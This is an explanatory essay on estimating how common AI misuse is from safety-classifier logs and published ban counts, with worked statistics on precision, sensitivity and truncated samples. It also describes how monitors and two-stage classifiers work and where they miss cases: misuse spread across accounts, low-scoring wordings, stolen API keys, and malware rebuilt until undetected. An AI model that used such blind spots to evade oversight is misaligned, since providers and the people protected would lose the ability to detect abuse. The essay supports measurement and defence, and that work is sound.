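# Estimating how common AI misuse is when the safety classifier's log shows only what it flagged

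## What a safety classifier's log shows and what it leaves out

A safety classifier is a program that reads what people send to an AI system, and often what the system sends back, and estimates whether the exchange breaks the provider's rules. AI companies run classifiers over their traffic to block answers on topics such as nerve agents and to find accounts that need a closer look. The obvious source for estimating how common misuse is would be the classifier's log, which usually covers only the requests the classifier flagged. It omits the harmful requests that the classifier missed and includes some harmless ones flagged by mistake. Statisticians have long had methods for data in which values beyond a cutoff are missing. Whether those methods can recover the true amount of misuse depends a good deal on what the log contains.

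### From request to log entry

The classifier first gives each request a *score*, a number that is higher for requests it rates as more likely to be harmful. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free classifier for developers, gives an example in which the input is a frame from a war film. The output is a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, including 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, followed by a true-or-false verdict on each category, which is true only for violence.

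The classifier flags every request that scores at or above a *threshold*, and no others. A *flag* means only that the score reached the threshold. OpenAI warns developers that even a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

The systems that guard the largest models are more elaborate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cheap probe, which reads numbers that the model computes anyway on the way to its answer, scores every exchange. When the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a more expensive classifier scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 into a final score. The researchers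 ran this in the background on a month of live traffic from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. (For the 94.5% of traffic that never reached the expensive classifier, no combined score exists at all, low or high.)

Companies often set a classifier's threshold according to how many flags they can tolerate. For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Setting a threshold this way partly determines in advance how many flags the log will contain. The four systems the paper compares refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, or between 360 and 730 queries per million. Differences in the traffic may explain some of that spread, but the flag count can clearly double without misuse doubling.

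### An invented log of 500 flags

Suppose people send a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the classifier flags 500. (The numbers are invented, though the flag rate is the same 0.05%.) Companies often have people check flags. OpenAI, for example, says its team may review flagged content before deciding what to do. Suppose also that reviewers read all 500 flagged requests, make no mistakes, and find that 159 are harmful and 341 are not.

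| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 159 | 841 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 341 | 998,659 | 999,000 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates describe this table:

- *Prevalence*, the share of all requests that are harmful: 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%. This is the thing everyone wants to know.
- *Sensitivity* (also called recall), the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags: 159 / 1,000 = 15.9%.
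- The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags: 341 / 999,000 = 0.034%.
- *Precision*, the share of flagged requests that are harmful: 159 / 500, or about 32%.

Of these, the reviewers can calculate only precision from the flags. Sensitivity and prevalence both depend on the 841 harmful requests that nobody reviewed.

The raw count of 500 flags is half the true number of misuse cases, 1,000. Reviewing the flags removes 341 false positives and lowers the count to 159, less than a sixth of the true figure. Review makes the estimate much worse because the false positives had partly offset the 841 cases the classifier missed, and review does not add those cases to the count.

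In general, the ratio of flags to harmful requests equals sensitivity divided by precision (here 0.159 / 0.318 = 0.5). The raw flag count matches the number of harmful requests only when sensitivity and precision are equal, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A precision of 32% looks like the work of a bad classifier. Mostly it comes from the rarity of harm. Write *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, and then

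$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When *p* is tiny, harmless requests so outnumber harmful ones that even a very small *f* produces many incorrect flags. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier far more sensitive than the one above catches 99% of harmful requests and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 9% of its flags are correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which concerns users in distress rather than misuse, makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

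Here is the same classifier at several levels of prevalence.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 1,989 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 10,890 | 91% |

The raw count understated misuse by half in the invented log, but it overstates misuse elevenfold when the traffic contains 100 harmful requests. So a flag count is not a safe minimum. It is also a poor guide to trends, because flags less than double when harmful requests rise tenfold, from 100 to 1,000.

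The false-positive rate therefore matters a great deal, and it is hard to determine before deployment. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which studies language models as classifiers for jobs like email screening, gives an example in which a 1% false-positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. It also warns that a threshold tuned on test data can produce a substantially different false-positive rate in live use. If the rate in the table were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, there would be about a thousand more false flags per million requests, even with no change in misuse.

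These rates are also easy to confuse. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. The paper itself counts refusals among all production queries. In the invented log, the false-positive rate is 0.034% and the refusal rate among all queries is 0.05%. The difference is the harmful requests that the classifier caught.

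### Three kinds of log

The full table above is available only to whoever invented it. Real logs preserve parts of it, and it matters which parts.

The barest log lists only the 500 flags, perhaps with a category for each. This can be deliberate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a monitoring system for business customers who don't want OpenAI to hold readable copies of their prompts. Automated software examines the text, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of each alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a counterpart that sends the flags to the customer, whose staff confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Under either arrangement, the split between 159 and 341 may exist only in the customers' files, in which case the company that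 runs the classifier can't compute even the classifier's precision without their help.

A log may also keep the scores of the flagged requests. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, says that the company normally removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days, but keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A flagged chat's scores can therefore outlast its text by about five years, during which nobody can check whether the flag was right. Researchers can still try to fit a curve to the scores above the threshold and extend it below. This requires the scores to share one scale, which may change when the classifier is upgraded. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so rules based on its scores may need recalibrating.

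The fullest of the three logs records the total number of requests as well as the flags and scores. A company that bills by usage presumably has this total somewhere, even if the safety team's log omits it. Outsiders who read a published count of flags often don't have the total.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of incomplete sample by whether the number of cases beyond some limit is known. A *truncated sample* leaves out those cases and gives no count of them. A car insurer with a $500 deductible (the part of each loss that the driver pays) has a truncated sample of accidents, because drivers don't report a $300 scrape and the insurer can't tell how many such scrapes there were. A *censored sample* includes a count of the cases beyond the limit but not their values. If a marathon's organisers stop the clock after six hours with 40 runners still on the course, they know that 40 runners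 took longer than six hours but not how long each would have taken.

A log that records only flagged requests and their scores, without the total number of requests, is truncated. Adding the total makes the data censored, because we then know how many requests scored below the threshold but not their exact scores. With 500 flags in a million requests, that number is 999,500. The total also lets us estimate the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that were flagged, provided that reviewers have checked the flags. If they found that 341 of the 500 flagged requests were harmless, the rate is about 341 divided by a million, or 0.034%, since nearly all requests are harmless.

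A million requests produced 500 flags and 159 confirmed harmful cases, but the log does not show how many of the 999,500 unflagged requests were harmful. These figures would be the same with 200 harmful requests and a sensitivity of 79.5%, or with 10,000 harmful requests and a sensitivity of 1.6%. To tell these possibilities apart, an analyst needs an assumption about the scores below the threshold or information from outside the log.

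The simplest way to get information from outside the log is to examine the unflagged requests, which companies may still have for a while. In its documentation on customer data, OpenAI says that by default it generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API (the interface through which other software calls its models) and keeps them for up to 30 days. Those logs may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. During that time, someone could in principle search the unflagged requests for the 841. Under a different setting, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and read only the content that its classifiers detect, which is enough to measure precision but not sensitivity. Another setting allows it to keep flagged content plus a sample of requests. If that is a *probability sample*, meaning that every request had a known, non-zero chance of selection, it could be used to estimate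 misuse across all traffic.

### Harmful under which rules, and counted in what

In practice, a "harmful" request is one that falls under a written policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Usage Policy, which sets out how people may use the model, and several classifiers that run at the same time, each designed to detect a specific kind of violation. The rules behind the weapons classifier permit help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals. A request for a phishing email is outside that classifier's subject, however much damage the email might do, so the 0.05% flag rate doesn't measure how common such requests are.

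Small changes in a policy's wording can move requests between rows of the table. OpenAI's moderation categories cover any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", so the flag on the war film is correct, though few people would call the frame misuse. Under the same categories, hateful content aimed at chess players counts as harassment, not hate. If a company widens its policy, some of the 341 false positives become true positives. Some of the 998,659 harmless requests without flags may also become misuse, and there are so many of them that a small fraction could far outnumber the original 1,000 misuse requests.

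Careful reviewers also disagree. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether model responses in mental-health conversations were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the model's answers rather than users' requests, but their disagreement is a reason to doubt that a second team of reviewers would arrive at exactly 159.

Then there is the unit. One can count messages, conversations or accounts, and the answers differ by amounts that no fixed factor converts. OpenAI's figures for users in distress show this well:

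| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is seven times the share of messages in the first row, three times in the second and five times in the third. The two figures in the suicide row also use different definitions, since the one for users covers only explicit indicators and the one for messages includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. OpenAI says the estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods.

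A change of unit can also look like a change in performance. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version of Anthropic's system raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations. Anthropic compares this with the newer system's 0.05% and reports an 87% drop, but the newer figure is a share of queries. A conversation can contain many queries and presumably counts as refused if any one of them is refused, so some of the drop may come from the change of unit.

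For misuse, the choice between counting requests and counting accounts probably matters most. Suppose that the 1,000 harmful requests in the invented log came from 50 accounts, 20 from each, and that the classifier had an independent 15.9% chance of flagging each request. An account would avoid being flagged with probability 0.841<sup>20</sup>, about 3%, so the log would contain at least one flag for about 48 of the 50. Sensitivity is therefore 16% by request and 97% by account. Precision, however, is lower by account than by request. If the 341 false positives came from 341 different innocent accounts, only 48 of the 389 flagged accounts, about 12%, would belong to people misusing the system.

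That calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably too optimistic, since someone who finds a wording that scores low will keep using it. Still, companies do act on repetition. OpenAI classifies each request to GPT-5 by risk but applies the consequences to the organisation that sent it. Repeated high-risk results bring a warning, and if they continue past a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access. A count of such penalties is therefore a count of organisations, and it could stay flat while the number of harmful requests multiplied.

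Some misuse exists only in a pattern of requests. Anthropic mentions automated influence operations, which may look like violations only in aggregate, and both companies now want to monitor activity across sessions and accounts because the most serious cases can spread over many of them. A classifier might correctly score every request in such a case as harmless. Counting violating requests would then put the prevalence of this misuse at zero, and lowering the classifier's threshold would not find it.

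## Anthropic's published counts of banned accounts and detected misuse

People outside an AI company don't see its classifiers' logs, only the totals it publishes, such as the number of accounts it has banned. Anthropic publishes that number for each half-year on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. In February 2025, it reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. It reported 690,000 bans in its August 2025 update, 1.45 million in its January 2026 update, and 11.4 million in its latest update, from July 2026.

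| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of accounts Anthropic bans depends on how much misuse there is, which rules Anthropic enforces and how well it detects violations. Bans fell by more than a third in early 2025, doubled by the end of that year and then grew almost eightfold. Misuse may have changed by that much, but the rules also changed over these two years, and detection may have too.

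### What Anthropic bans accounts for

In its updates covering 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic gave violations of its Usage Policy as the only reason for bans. Since January 2026 it has also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. The longer list may reflect a change in practice or only describe the old practice more fully. Anthropic doesn't break down the total number of bans by reason.

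Some of the added grounds have little to do with harm. In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, including those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the year before. So the 11.4 million may include an accountant at a Russian company who used Claude to tidy a spreadsheet, as well as people who used it to write ransomware.

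The Usage Policy has changed too. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on cybersecurity and on agentic use, in which the model carries out long tasks by itself. They took effect on 15 September 2025, partway through the period covered by the count of 1.45 million. The next count will also cover two versions of the policy, because Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Most of that revision clarifies existing rules, but it also addresses abusive behaviour toward the models and draws on patterns of misuse that Anthropic had detected over the previous year.

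Not everyone who breaks the rules gets banned. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may respond to a suspected violation with a warning or by throttling the account, and it treats real-time blocks on particular outputs separately from action against accounts. The count of banned accounts presumably leaves out users who only received a warning and includes a user five times if they had five accounts banned.

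### How the total can double without more misuse

Write *H* for the number of accounts that broke the rules in some period, *s* for sensitivity (here the share of those accounts that Anthropic caught and banned) and *F* for false positives, the banned accounts that hadn't broken any rule. Then

$$\text{bans} = H \times s + F$$

Anthropic publishes only the left-hand side of the equation. In both of the hypothetical histories below, the service has 100 million accounts throughout, and the total rises from 690,000 to 1.45 million, as it did during 2025.

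| | Rule-breaking accounts | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positives | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000,000 | 2% | 30% | 90,000 | 690,000 |
| After better detection | 2,000,000 | 2% | 65% | 150,000 | 1,450,000 |
| After more misuse | 4,533,000 | 4.5% | 30% | 90,000 | 1,450,000 |

Nobody could tell the last two rows apart from the number of bans.

Sensitivity can jump because it is an average over many detectors. Besides the specialised classifiers, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports and a system that compares uploaded images with known illegal ones. If Anthropic adds a classifier for a type of violation that it used to miss almost entirely, bans go up even if people's behaviour doesn't change.

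The total can also double if the number of users doubles while prevalence and sensitivity stay constant. Anthropic gives no count of active accounts alongside its count of bans. According to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was 8.4 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. Bans rose 7.9-fold between the half-years that contain those quarters. Revenue is a bad proxy for the number of accounts, since a few large businesses can pay more than millions of individuals, but growth in use could plausibly explain a good part of the rise in bans.

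Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the newest total implies that the number of rule-breaking accounts is at least the number of bans minus the false positives. Appeals give a rough estimate of the false positives. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, so there were at least that many false positives if all of those bans were mistakes. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 10.6% of the 11.4 million bans, or 1.2 million, were mistakes. That is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, though some innocent people won't appeal either, and reviewers can also be wrong.

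Even with 1.2 million mistaken bans, at least 10.2 million accounts broke some rule in the first half of 2026. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts a year earlier, so just as many accounts could have been breaking rules then only if it was catching fewer than 7% of them. That isn't impossible, but it is a much stronger claim than "detection improved". These figures also count accounts rather than people, and one operation that opens accounts automatically could supply a great many of them.

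The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%, which is some evidence that a larger share of the newer bans were mistakes. Lowering thresholds to catch more violators would be expected to cause more mistaken bans. But the success rate would also rise if reviewers became more generous, and some of the appeals may concern bans from the previous period.

Anthropic has published one figure as a share of a total. When it filed to go public in October 2026, it estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers only customers whom Anthropic identified, and the rules include its commercial terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company expanded its detection and enforcement in August and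 September, and expects the share to shrink as a result. Anthropic also warned that the estimate may change as monitoring uncovers violations it had missed. Because better detection can raise the figure and stricter enforcement can lower it, the figure could stay flat next year despite large changes in both.

### Child-safety reports, by method of detection

A breakdown by method of detection helps with part of this problem. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. It reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. For the first half of 2026 it gives 15,079 reports, divided as follows:

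| How Anthropic found the material | Reports, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Matching against known images | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other reports, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |
| Not accounted for in the breakdown | 254 |
| Total | 15,079 |

Image matching computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each upload and compares it with the hashes of images investigators already know, so it can't recognise a new image. Until the second half of 2025, hash matching was the only method Anthropic mentioned, so Anthropic presumably detected almost none of the new material uploaded before then. The classifier's 2,018 reports therefore don't show that uploads rose by 2,018, because some or all of that material could have gone unnoticed in earlier periods.

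The new classifier can't explain most of the increase, however. Hash matches alone came to 12,614, more than twenty times the 613 of a year earlier, when matching was the only method. The switch from counting pieces of content to counting reports doesn't look like the cause either, since a report that bundles several images would make the newer number smaller. The cause could be more uploads of known material, from more users or more per user, a longer list of fingerprints, or wider scanning. The same comparison isn't possible for July–December 2025, the period in which Anthropic first mentioned classifiers and the total rose eightfold, because Anthropic gives no breakdown for it.

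### The 832 accounts banned for hacking

Anthropic has published much more detail than a total for one small group of bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

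Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of the study, gives the main results. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", or working through a network from one compromised machine to the next. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

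The researchers chose these accounts from the cyber bans because there was enough detail about what the accounts had done to map their techniques. That favours someone who spends a month breaking into companies over someone who asks for one piece of malware and loses the account that afternoon. The median account used 16 different techniques, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests fairly heavy users. So 67% is the share of well-documented, banned hackers who used Claude for malware, usually along with other things. The share among everyone who tries to use Claude for hacking could be higher or lower. It is probably lower if Anthropic's classifiers are better at recognising malware than at recognising an inconspicuous question about somebody's network.

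The risk scores also draw partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so a change in those classifiers could alter both which accounts entered the study and what scores they received. Each account's score, from 0 to 100, adds up the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues added these rather than multiplying them so that an actor with working malware but no known victim wouldn't score zero.

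To see how much improved detection could change the headline result, suppose the service has 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk hackers throughout the year, and Anthropic gets better at catching only the higher-risk group.

| | Low-risk actors banned | Higher-risk actors banned | Higher-risk share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half: 20% of each group caught | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Second half: 20% of low-risk and 51% of higher-risk caught | 200 | 255 | 56% |

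The higher-risk share of bans rises from 33% to 56%, while the higher-risk share of hackers stays at one third. The share in the study would also be 56%, without any change to a classifier, if detection stayed at 20% for both groups but investigators wrote up only 78 of the 200 low-risk accounts.

This example shows a possibility and not what happened. Anthropic hasn't published detection rates for the two groups. It does help to see how large the change in detection would have to be, though. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts in the sample is

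$$\frac{\text{higher-risk in sample}}{\text{low-risk in sample}} = \frac{\text{higher-risk actors}}{\text{low-risk actors}} \times \frac{\text{rate at which higher-risk actors enter the sample}}{\text{rate at which low-risk actors enter it}}$$

In the study, the ratio of higher-risk to low-risk actors in the sample rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28, a factor of 2.5. Selection could explain the whole rise only if higher-risk actors became 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. If they became only 1.5 times as likely, and the sample was representative at first, the true share of higher-risk actors still rose from 33% to 46%. If higher-risk actors got better at hiding, the true rise was larger than the published one.

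Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. They argue that the danger also grew, because more actors were asking for help with work inside networks they had already entered. For instance, requests for help finding valid accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These figures support their view less than they seem to, because they come from the same 832 accounts, and a sample that had tilted towards higher-risk actors would show more work inside compromised networks anyway.

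A repeat of the study would be even harder to interpret. The researchers say Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and is expanding them to catch the techniques associated with high scores. These changes are sensible, but they should raise the higher-risk share of future bans even if hackers' behavior stays the same.

### What the threat reports are good for

These reports are meant to describe attackers, so it would be unfair to hold all this against them. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from spyware to fake dating apps. Anthropic says at the start that the cases "aren’t typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

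One good case is enough for that purpose. The report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Network defenders can conclude that a new detection rule may stay effective for less time than it used to, however many groups work this way.

Case studies also show how severe the misuse was, which a count of accounts leaves out. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A total of 11.4 million bans would count each account they used the same as an account banned for being in the wrong country.

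A count of offending accounts could completely miss someone who uses stolen credentials, or count the victims instead. In one case, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that connect customers' software to Claude. The hacktivist's traffic was mixed in with that of the keys' real owners.

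The report's evidence is weaker where it implies how much misuse there is. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos will do for an attacker. The safeguards may well be the reason. But *H* × *s* is zero whether nobody misuses a model or the misuse all goes undetected. Distinguishing these cases requires searching traffic that the detectors didn't select, such as the 133 million unscreened exchanges from contractors that Anthropic later reviewed.

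## Galton's trotting horses: fitting a bell curve to the part above a cut-off

If nobody searches the unflagged traffic, an analyst can still try to extrapolate from the flagged part, using a method statisticians first worked out for horses. Suppose the log keeps each flagged request's score and reviewers have picked out the harmful ones. If the scores of all harmful requests follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), the ones above the threshold form its right-hand end, and the shape of that end gives some indication of how many harmful requests scored below the threshold.

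### Horses too slow for the register

In the 1890s, the American Trotting Association published *Wallace's Year Book*, which listed horses that had trotted a mile in 2 minutes 30 seconds or less while pulling a two-wheeled cart. *A Historical Account*, a chapter on the origins of the field, explains that nobody recorded the slower horses or even counted them, so the list was a truncated sample.

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton wanted to use the register to study heredity. In *An examination into the registered speeds of American trotting horses* (1897), he assumed that the times of all trotters followed a bell curve and estimated its centre and spread from the fast horses alone. The statistician Karl Pearson wrote in his biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that he believed this was the first attempt to fit an incomplete series.

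Before fitting the curve, Galton threw out the horses with times between 2:29 and 2:30. Pearson suggests these didn't belong with the rest because the registrars may have let in some horses that were slightly too slow, or because many owners may have stopped pushing their horses once they qualified. Galton then located the peak of the curve by eye from a plot. For the 982 records of 1893, he put the median time at 2:26, with a quarter of all horses more than 5 seconds faster.

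Pearson repeated the exercise more systematically in the opening paper of the second volume of *Biometrika* (1902). He used the fact that the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola. The logarithms of the number of horses in each one-second band should therefore lie along part of a parabola, and fitting a parabola to them gives the position of the bell curve's peak. Pearson thought Galton's approximations were probably close enough for their purpose, and offered his own method for cases that needed more accuracy, such as the marks of exam candidates after a preliminary test has removed the weakest, or the heights of soldiers in a regiment with a minimum height.

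For 1893, Pearson's method put the centre at 2:28 and the distance to the quartile at 5.96 seconds, compared with Galton's 2:26 and 5 seconds. About 66% of trotters were fast enough to beat 2:29 under Galton's curve, but only about 55% under Pearson's, so Pearson's curve implies a total number of horses about a fifth larger. Neither man was trying to count horses, but the example is a warning to anyone estimating a total that small-looking changes to the curve can change the result substantially.

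The horses were also a fairly easy case. In Pearson's fit to the 1892 records, the peak falls at 2:28.86, just inside the cut-off, so about half the curve is visible. The invented log shows only 159 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) describes the work that followed Galton's. In 1908 Pearson and Alice Lee estimated the curve by the method of moments, choosing the curve whose mean and variance above the cut-off match the observed ones. In 1931 R. A. Fisher used maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes the observed data most probable. Cohen (1950), in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Normal Populations*, assumed a known cut-off and derived equations that a person could solve by repeated approximation with printed tables.

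### From the visible scores to the total

Write μ for the mean of all harmful scores, σ for their standard deviation and *T* for the threshold. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}$$

is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the mean. Write φ for the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point. The share of harmful requests that score above the threshold is

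$$s = 1 - \Phi(\alpha)$$

which is the classifier's sensitivity.

A score can appear in the log only if it is at least *T*, so the part of the curve above *T* has to be scaled up until its area is 1. The probability density of a visible score *x* is therefore

$$f(x \mid x \ge T) = \frac{\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi(\alpha)}$$

The likelihood of *n* visible scores is the product of *n* such terms. Its logarithm, leaving out a constant, is

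$$\ell(\mu,\sigma) = -n\log\sigma - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(x_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - n\log\bigl(1-\Phi(\alpha)\bigr)$$

The first two terms are the same as for a complete sample, and the last corrects for truncation. Without it, we would be treating the visible scores as the whole population, and would conclude that every harmful request scores high.

To get the visible mean, measure scores in standard deviations from the true mean, so that *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ. The slope of φ at *z* is −*z*φ(*z*), so the integral of *z*φ(*z*) from α upwards is simply φ(α). Dividing by the area above α gives the average of *z* among visible cases:

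$$\lambda = \frac{\varphi(\alpha)}{1-\Phi(\alpha)}$$

Integration by parts gives 1 + αλ for the average of *z*². The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so, back in the original units,

$$\text{visible mean} = \mu + \sigma\lambda, \qquad \text{visible variance} = \sigma^2\,(1+\alpha\lambda-\lambda^2)$$

The analyst knows the two left-hand sides from the log and solves for μ and σ. This is the method of moments, and it turns out to be maximum likelihood as well. del Castillo (1994), in *The Singly Truncated Normal Distribution*, shows that the two sets of equations are the same for this curve and never have more than one solution. With μ and σ in hand, the estimated total is

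$$\hat N = \frac{n}{\hat s} = \frac{\text{visible cases}}{\text{fitted share above the threshold}}$$

### Two curves for the same 159 requests

Suppose the scores of the 1,000 harmful requests in the invented log follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the threshold is 3. (These scores can be any number, unlike scores between 0 and 1.) The threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, so 15.9% of the harmful requests, or 159, score above it. If the fit recovers this curve exactly, the estimated total is 159 / 0.159, or 1,000, which is correct.

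Now take a different curve, with mean −1 and standard deviation 2.5.

| | Mean 1, SD 2 | Mean −1, SD 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of visible scores | 4.05 | 4.06 |
| Standard deviation of visible scores | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share above the threshold | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Total implied by 159 visible cases | 1,000 | 2,900 |

Above the threshold the curves are nearly the same. Their visible means differ by 0.01 and their visible standard deviations by 0.05. With 159 cases, each of these statistics varies by about 0.07 from sample to sample by chance. An analyst could therefore easily fit the second curve to data from the first, and would then report nearly three times as much misuse.

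Daskalakis and colleagues give a two-dimensional version of the puzzle. They plot a thousand points from each of two very different bell curves, keeping only points that fall inside a small box, and ask the reader to guess which plot came from which curve. The puzzle can be solved in principle, because Hotelling and Tukey, whose 1940s proofs they cite, showed that the exact mean and variance inside a known region determine the whole bell curve. However, a finite sample gives only estimates of that mean and variance.

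Del Castillo's solution for α depends only on the standard deviation of the visible scores divided by the average amount by which they exceed the threshold. In the first column above, that ratio is 0.89 / 1.05, or 0.85. Here is what other ratios would imply for the same 159 requests.

| Ratio | Fitted share above the threshold | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 50% | 318 |
| 0.85 | 15.9% | 1,000 |
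| 0.89 | 5.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.91 | 2.3% | 7,000 |
| 0.94 | 0.13% | 118,000 |
| 1 or more | No bell curve fits | None |

In a sample of 159, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.05, which is roughly how much the ratio changes when the number of harmful requests goes from 1,000 to 7,000.

Pearson's parabola helps to explain the last row. A parabola bends visibly near its peak, and the bend shows where the peak is. Far down one side it is almost straight, so many parabolas with distant peaks fit that piece about equally well. A perfectly straight line corresponds to an exponential curve, which falls steadily from the threshold and has a ratio of exactly 1. If the sample's ratio is 1 or more, the best fit is that exponential curve, which has no peak below the threshold and gives no estimate of the total.

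The procedure can also return a bell curve for data that didn't come from one. When del Castillo drew 5,000 samples of 50 values each from an exponential curve, the ratio was 1 or more in about 36% of them. In the other 64%, the procedure would have returned a bell curve, and so a total.

### How many harmful flags a useful estimate takes

Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood falls around its peak. When it falls sharply, nearby curves fit the data much worse. The inverse of the information gives the approximate variance of the estimates. Daskalakis and colleagues show that the information from one visible case is a covariance matrix. In one dimension, up to a change of scale, it is *C*, the covariance matrix of *z* and *z*² among the visible cases.

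The variance of the estimated total also depends on how fast the fitted share changes as the curve changes. The logarithm of the share changes at a rate *d*, which is the average of (*z*, *z*²) among visible cases minus its average among all cases. Putting the two together,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log \hat N) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, d^{\mathsf T} C^{-1} d$$

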